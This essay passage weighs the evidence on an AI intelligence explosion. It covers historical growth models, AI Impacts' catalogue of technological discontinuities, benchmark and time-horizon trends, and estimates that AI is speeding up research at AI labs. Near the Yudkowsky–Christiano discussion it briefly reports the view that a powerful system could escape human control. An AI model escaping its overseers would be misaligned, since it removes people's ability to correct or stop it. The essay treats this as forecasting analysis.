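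Roodman tested the smooth alternative with more careful statistics than earlier work. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, but random shocks push output up or down, and their effects carry over into later growth. A plague, for instance, could delay an invention by centuries. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model implies that each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5. In the median simulation, output reaches infinity in 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

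That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman shows where it goes wrong. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicts, and has been slower since 1960. The predicted date also gets later as data are added. When Roodman used the same data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. In a similar exercise in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from 1300 to 1950 point to infinite output in the late twentieth century. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In one of Roodman's simulations, growth uses up natural resources and the economy collapses.

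The data may be too poor for this comparison to be useful. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found almost no support for a long hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Both Kremer and Roodman rely on a 1978 population atlas whose compilers jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

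The apparent acceleration in ancient population growth depends on one uncertain estimate. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.06 percent a year from then until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, growth slowed from 0.04 percent a year in the first period to 0.03 percent in the second. Nobody knows the population in AD 1 well enough to rule out an error of that size.

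The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the comments on Garfinkel's post, but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a model with three separate growth modes ought to fit better than a smooth curve because it has more adjustable numbers, yet it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and growth clearly rose over several centuries. In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that those episodes are over. But past jumps don't rule out another, and Hanson forecasts one. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

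Garfinkel seems right that the ancient data can't distinguish the two accounts. Without a reliable growth curve, defenders of an intelligence explosion can't extrapolate to predict when one would happen. This helps critics less than it might seem, because both accounts include at least one enormous rise in the growth rate. The main question is then whether AI would resemble the causes of that rise.

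### Could AI repair the loop?

Kremer's loop stopped because extra output no longer produced extra people. AI could restart it, since a company can spend extra income on chips and run more AI workers on them. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as a way to turn money into researchers.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, works out the economic version of the argument. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and so doubling in less than three years, and puts the probability of this by 2100 at more than 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also emphasise that AI workers, unlike human ones, can multiply as fast as the economy can pay for them.

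Today, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than double the output. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, doubling them would double output even without new ideas, and any new ideas would raise output further.

By a rough calculation, growth could accelerate even if research contributed little. If r is only 0.3, roughly the figure for the American economy, doubling the research effort would eventually improve technology by about 23 percent. An economy with twice the machines and AI workers would therefore produce almost 2.5 times as much. It could reinvest the surplus and grow faster in the next round. Falling research productivity wouldn't prevent this, because the number of machines would grow along with the number of ideas.

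Natural resources might prevent acceleration. If land, minerals and other fixed resources accounted for a tenth of production, as Roodman assumes in some simulations, doubling everything else would raise output about 2.3-fold, and growth could still accelerate. If their share were one third, Kremer's generous figure for land, output would rise only 1.95-fold and growth would slow down. Fixed resources matter much less in a modern economy than on a medieval farm, but they could become scarce again if everything else were abundant.

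MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to research. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. While AI does a tiny part of the work, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to the rate of AI labour. This holds only if AI can do the same research as people, rather than a large amount of some other work.

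Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. Tasks that only humans can do would limit the economy as they limit AI research, and many more of those tasks are physical in the wider economy. Governments might restrict AI, and factories and power plants take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The theory doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because the restored loop requires AI to become a near-complete substitute for human workers, and we can't tell from economic history whether it will.

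### Nordhaus's search for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of such substitution in economic statistics. He argues that if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, they will come to make up most of the economy as they get cheaper, and growth will accelerate. Otherwise, the inputs that improve slowly will hold back growth, however cheap computing becomes.

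Easy substitution should have measurable effects before growth explodes. Productivity growth should accelerate, for example, and a rising share of national income should go to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Nordhaus found that most of the tests for such effects failed, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but even if those trends continued, the economy would not reach the critical point for roughly another century.

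These tests are good evidence that several decades of cheaper computing did not set off explosive growth. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, because the data predate such AI and because a new sector can grow very fast before it shows up in national statistics. Suppose that fully automated firms make up 0.1 percent of the economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. In the first year they add only 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice among the usual fluctuations. Seven years later they add about 9 points. A test based on national averages would miss this growth for most of that time and detect it too late to give much warning.

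The example also assumes that automated firms keep doubling, which is the point in dispute. Many sectors have grown this fast while they were small and then slowed as they ran out of customers or materials. Nordhaus's results are a reason to expect automated firms to slow too, unless AI can replace people more completely than earlier information technology could.

### Capability is not output

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about what AI systems can do, while growth statistics measure what people buy and sell. AI capability could therefore rise a long way before economic output did. Thorstad treats claims about economic growth separately, describing them as weaker claims that deserve serious consideration.

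So far, the effect on output has been small. Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent if the stock market boom is included. The effect is modest for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent estimate measures construction and equipment, so it would be about the same even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. The productivity figures are more relevant, and there is no sign in them yet that the old loop is running again.

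New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that it took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half the mechanical power in American factories, some four decades after the first central power stations opened. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

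In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect something similar from AI. They call it transformative and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. A hospital, for instance, can't fully use a better diagnostic system until it has changed its procedures, trained its staff and settled who is responsible for mistakes.

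This is a strong reason to doubt that world output would double within months of a breakthrough, but a much weaker reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion. AI companies build the systems that do AI research and are also the first to use them, so they don't have to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory before a better model can help train the next one. They do have to reorganise their own work, but a few companies with a direct interest in doing so can change faster than a whole economy.

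The three authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds, and no quick test shows whether a new line of research will be worth pursuing for the next two years. If the chasm persists, people will still have to decide which lines to pursue, and slow human judgement would limit the loop even inside an AI company.

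## Histories of technologies: how often progress jumps

World output reflects thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one can fail to show up in the total. To find out how often progress jumps, researchers have to look at technologies one at a time. The most extensive attempt is by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether AI might suddenly leap ahead. It looked for discontinuities, meaning single steps worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

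### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. They collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each case they pursued, they chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, and collected historical records of it.

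They then compared each new record with the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stands at 600 units. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. An explosive's power can be expressed as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that pace, the just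 over eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years. A linear trend through the rounded figures would give about three million years. The exact number therefore means little, but all three estimates are far above a century.

Finally, the researchers judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough to make the new record surprising. If so, they called the discontinuity robust.

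### Ten large jumps

The investigation covered 37 trends, or 38 by some of its counts. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five produced one equal to 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for that to be remarkable. The ten discontinuities of more than 100 years are listed below.

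| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
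| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

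Several of these jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, because the transatlantic record now reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed. Missiles were bound to produce an even bigger jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross the ocean only if it first reaches thousands of miles an hour. Grace points out that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

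Two of the jumps came from surprises in physics. One was nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The other was in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees Celsius over absolute zero, but in 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at more than 90.

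In other cases, progress jumped because somebody wanted something that nobody had wanted before. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, so a small shell that could hit nothing smaller than a city was enough. Engineers might have built either one much earlier if anyone had seen a reason to.

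More generally, the sixteen trends that measured a feature other than a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none had a large discontinuity. Six is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because when many people are trying to improve something, they will usually have taken the intermediate steps before anyone can make a large jump.

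### How common are jumps?

Of the 38 trends, 32 percent had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That figure is weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. The trends also overlap, and four of the ten large events concern the speed of crossing the same ocean. Even so, Grace thought large discontinuities were more common than expected, since the team kept finding them where it hadn't been looking.

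Nuño Sempere, a researcher with experience in forecasting, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big, and Sempere guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust after a proper investigation, which leaves about 4 in 50. Excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. Together these figures imply that a technology picked at random has roughly a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large and robust discontinuity.

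Sempere's judgements were quick and subjective, and Sempere suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. A researcher who had worked on the larger investigation checked the cases covered by both studies. Three of the seven that Sempere considered big had turned out to be large and robust, so the true number might be nearer 5 in 50 than 4. The researcher also objected that some entries, such as robotics, were broad, while others, such as condoms, were narrow. A broad field contains many technologies and counts as discontinuous if any one of them jumped, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere replied that big discontinuities were equally common among broad and narrow entries, at 24 percent. The list may still be biased, because Wikipedia's editors presumably chose technologies that had changed the world.

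The AI Impacts data also give an average chance of a large jump of about 0.1 percent a year for each trend. The agreement is partly luck, because that average includes long early periods with few records, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. Large jumps seem to be uncommon but not extremely rare, and neither study supports a much more specific conclusion.

### The same event on another scale

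Nuclear weapons don't clearly show a jump when measured by cost instead of weight. The same AI Impacts study estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if development costs are included and divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

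The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump in communication speed only for short messages. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can also depend on the curve researchers expect. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, though by most measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. An intelligence explosion could cause the same ambiguity, because hyperbolic progress looks like a series of jumps to anyone who expects an exponential.

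Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. When the power of explosives doubled every 500 years, a fourfold improvement was a thousand-year jump. If better software cuts the computing power needed to train a language model to a third every year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a ten-year jump would require a 59,000-fold improvement. A hundredfold improvement overnight would amount to only about four years of progress, so AI could change extremely abruptly and still count as continuous by this standard.

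### Continuous is not the same as slow

A jump is a break in the curve that skips the levels a fast rise would pass through. The two often occur together. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

A change in the rate of progress often matters more than a jump. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104. The brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years. At the later rate, brightness grows a thousandfold in under eleven years. The cost of nuclear weapons may have followed a similar path. The blog post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*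 estimates that, per death, nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the Second World War, but only about a tenth as much by 1950.

Christiano uses this distinction to define a "slow" takeoff, as AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) explains. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling has to come before a two-year one. The definition limits how suddenly growth can accelerate, but not how fast it can become. If output doubled over four years and again in the fifth, the world economy would have quadrupled in five years. At its average growth rate between 1973 and 2019, quadrupling would take about 42 years.

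History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts checked estimates of world output and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The data for those periods are very poor. The industrial revolution fits the pattern because growth sped up gradually enough for a longer doubling to come first.

Christiano expects AI to follow the same pattern because a slightly worse version of a powerful system is usually easier to build and would be valuable enough for someone to build first. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten).

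The smooth path that Christiano describes is very steep. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he suggested that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, as in Solomonoff's example, research would reach sixteen times its original speed ten and a half months after the first doubling, which would be an intelligence explosion without a jump.

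"Slow" is therefore a misleading name. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the blogger Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may finish sooner than a sudden one, because if AI starts helping with research early, its contributions have more time to build on each other.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky replies that a smooth change in a technology need not have smooth effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. In hindsight, people can always find a quantity that rose steadily, but that may be little help to those who had to live through the effects.

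Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, shrinking about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this threshold between dying out and growing is separate from the jump in the power of explosives, which came from the greater energy stored in atomic nuclei. The history of improvements in explosives therefore neither supports nor undermines the analogy.

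The analogy shows that crossing a threshold can completely change the eventual outcome. Whether the change is also sudden depends on generation time. At a factor of 1.001 per generation, doubling takes 693 generations. Neutrons can go through that many in a fraction of a second, but if each generation were an AI system that took three months to develop, doubling would take about 173 years. Improvements in AI are likely to be much larger than 0.1 percent per generation, but a loop that has only just crossed the threshold could still start slowly, as in Burtsev's model. Christiano similarly argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this order but thinks the gap could be a month, or even an hour.

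Alexander doubts that the comparison works at all, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. An AI system that finds an improvement keeps it. If later improvements are harder to find, progress slows but doesn't reverse.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied to AI's effects on the world. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the advance merits a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from about 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The growth rate never changes, but the effects arrive almost all at once. Regulation could make these effects more sudden by keeping useful but imperfect systems off the market. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until a far more powerful system escapes human control, in which case Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

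Christiano answers that the measures people care about, such as revenue or the number of jobs AI can do, should also rise gradually, and he asks Yudkowsky to name one that won't. This is fair, because a theory that allows a hidden threshold anywhere is hard to test. But the aeroplane and the missile show that such thresholds exist, even if most technologies don't encounter one that matters.

### Which claims the record counts against

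Compressed progress requires a faster rate of improvement but not a jump, so the rarity of jumps in the past is no objection to it. Sharp changes of rate occurred in well over a third of the trends that AI Impacts studied. The sample is biased, so that fraction shouldn't be treated as a probability, but it is enough to show that a speed-up of this kind would be consistent with how technology has progressed before.

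A sustained software explosion doesn't need a jump either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though people might experience it as one. Its more relevant objection is that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. That lowers the prior probability of a sustained explosion, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody has counted such loops the way AI Impacts counted jumps, and few of them can have involved a technology that does its own research.

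The record counts most strongly against a takeoff within days. Such a takeoff would require either a single enormous jump in general ability or a rapid series of smaller steps. Large jumps were rarest in the qualities that people were trying hardest to improve, and AI companies are paying to improve general ability. Even the fastest series of smaller steps in the investigation took far longer than days. After the surprise of 1986, physicists took about two years to raise the temperature record for superconductors from roughly 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero. Some of the jumps that look instantaneous on a graph also took years of work, such as the transatlantic telegraph, which needed five attempts over nine years.

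People did all of that work at human speed, so these histories can't rule out a takeoff within days if AI systems could build and test their successors in hours. But they do put the burden of proof on anyone who expects one. The history of AI is a good place to look for that proof, because sudden gains in the abilities companies most want would be a warning that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

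## The record of AI progress so far

AI models master most tests within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer one by combining more than fifty tests into one score per model. Its scale is arbitrary. For reference, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

### Fourteen points a year

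Epoch AI calculates that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. The largest single increase in the record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026 was 6.6 points, when the first reasoning models came out. That was about a year of progress at the earlier rate, whereas AI Impacts required ten years of progress at once to call a jump a discontinuity.

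Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, five points above the previous one, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Epoch's trend line, extended to that month, gives about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The record is about five months ahead of the trend, but only just outside that interval. The comparison is slightly uneven because scores shift when Epoch re-estimates the index. GPT-4 scores 126 in the data behind the trend line, but 122 on a Globaia dashboard that includes the new record.

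There is good evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the shape of the speedup is uncertain. Its date is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

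The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. A new training method that works best on such tasks would explain the whole pattern, even if AI had done none of the research.

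### What a point is worth

Epoch's index of mathematical ability, one of the four measures, shows how such scales work. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are then e^(a(θ − b)), so equal gains in ability multiply the odds by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a model that gets 9 percent of such questions right will get 50 percent right after one gain, 91 percent after two and 99 percent after three. Ability rises in a straight line and the odds rise exponentially, but the percentage rises quickly and then almost stops.

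METR uses a more concrete scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. By METR's estimates, the horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or 3.6-fold growth a year, but every 131 days counting only from 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year. In October 2026, Tadepalli still put the doubling time at four to seven months.

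The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour. Estimates for the newest models are also less certain because METR has too few long tasks.

Time horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours but form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled almost eight times while the Epoch index rose by 29 points, or about 3.7 points per doubling. The same progress appears as exponential growth in time horizons and linear growth in the Epoch index.

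Even a logarithmic chart of time horizons can mislead. A model that can work for a year without losing track of its goal may need few new skills to work for two years, whereas going from one minute to two might take several. If so, horizons would eventually grow much faster even if the underlying research did not speed up. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* instead guessed that horizon growth would slow in 2026 and 2027. The Epoch index, at least, showed no slowdown up to November 2026.

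### Does computing power buy only linear gains?

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields, but it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Thorstad draws on this result to argue that if intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in hardware or software might make AI only steadily more intelligent, though this depends on the choice of scale.

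For chess and Go, the result follows largely from the Elo scale, on which a linear gain in rating means an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Under the conversion Erdil and colleagues used for chess, each doubling of computing speed multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

The argument is stronger for weather prediction, which does become exponentially harder the further ahead one forecasts. Small errors grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires data and calculations that are more precise by a constant factor. Farmers and airlines also care about days and degrees, so there is little reason to measure progress on a different scale that would make it look faster.

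For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale is the amount of research that AI can do. A straight line on the Epoch index would mean exponential growth in that amount if every 10 points doubled it, but linear growth if every 10 points added the same amount. Nobody knows how index points convert into research, so the finding by Thompson and colleagues can't show that returns to AI research are too low for an explosion. It does show that an exponential input need not produce an exponential output on a scale people care about.

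### Rising spending, shrinking gains

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the record refutes Good's loop. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 to 3.6 percentage points. El Louadi reasons that if AI were improving itself, improvements should take less effort over time.

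MMLU is a poor measure for this purpose because no model can score above 100 percent. A model that starts at 44 percent and gains 16.1 points eliminates 29 percent of its errors, while one that starts at 88 percent and gains only 3.6 points eliminates 30 percent. The yearly gain in points would have shrunk even if models had kept eliminating the same share of their errors each year.

El Louadi also presents a chart on which AI progress follows a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of training compute and a formula that relates compute to performance, not directly from test results. Better algorithms therefore could not have bent it, whether people or AI discovered them.

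Jones's equation allows progress to accelerate while the effort per doubling rises, so the premise that effort per improvement should fall is also mistaken. Rising effort is evidence of diminishing returns, but most defenders of an explosion accept that returns diminish.

Anthropic's account of its recent progress conflicts with El Louadi's claim that AI progress comes from using ever more hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute it used.

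Outside estimates of algorithmic progress measure software efficiency. Epoch AI compares scores on its index with the compute used to train each model, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Ho and Whitfill used in their estimate of r. If outsiders overestimate the compute that went into the newest models, they will underestimate how efficient the software is.

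Kaplan's statement undermines the claim that hardware explains most of the progress, but it doesn't show that AI is improving itself. People discover better algorithms too, and they need a lot of compute to test them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. El Louadi's stronger point is that, as of late 2025, human researchers had come up with every major new design, and the gains in self-improvement experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two. To see whether this is changing, one has to look at who does the research inside AI companies.

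### Agents that do research tasks

OpenAI gives its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimates that the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

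If the successful 46 percent took no human time and people did the rest at their usual speed, these tasks would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because someone has to find out which attempts failed. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate would rise if they simply got better at choosing. Part of any speed-up also comes from higher spending, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

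Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to write and studying the results. If every piece of code still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means the other work has become faster too, people do less of it for each piece of code, or the code has become longer or less useful.

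Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. The amount of code would then grow much faster than the number of successful ideas.

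Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. METR (2026) cites an earlier finding that people overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

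High scores on the Epoch index don't guarantee good work on less structured tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a better agent also isn't necessarily better at making further improvements. An agent may score higher on every test while the method for producing its successor stays the same.

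### Ten times the speed, twice the progress

Making researchers much faster can speed up AI progress by much less. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as fast while the compute for experiments stayed the same. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithms would improve about 3.2 times as fast, the square root of ten. But models also improve because companies spend more compute on training them. If growth in training compute had supplied half of the progress and didn't speed up, overall progress would be (3.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.1 times as fast. With the two-thirds weight for experiment compute that Ho and Whitfill prefer, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

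Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this reasoning in reverse to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold. Cotra calls this very uncertain. If Kaplan is right that algorithms supply most of the gains, the necessary speed-up should be near the low end. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but such estimates have a poor record.

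Cotra made this calculation because of new evidence that progress at Anthropic had in fact doubled.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. They measured the company's progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

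The result depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single step up followed by progress at the old rate, but that the public and unreleased models together do not fit this pattern.

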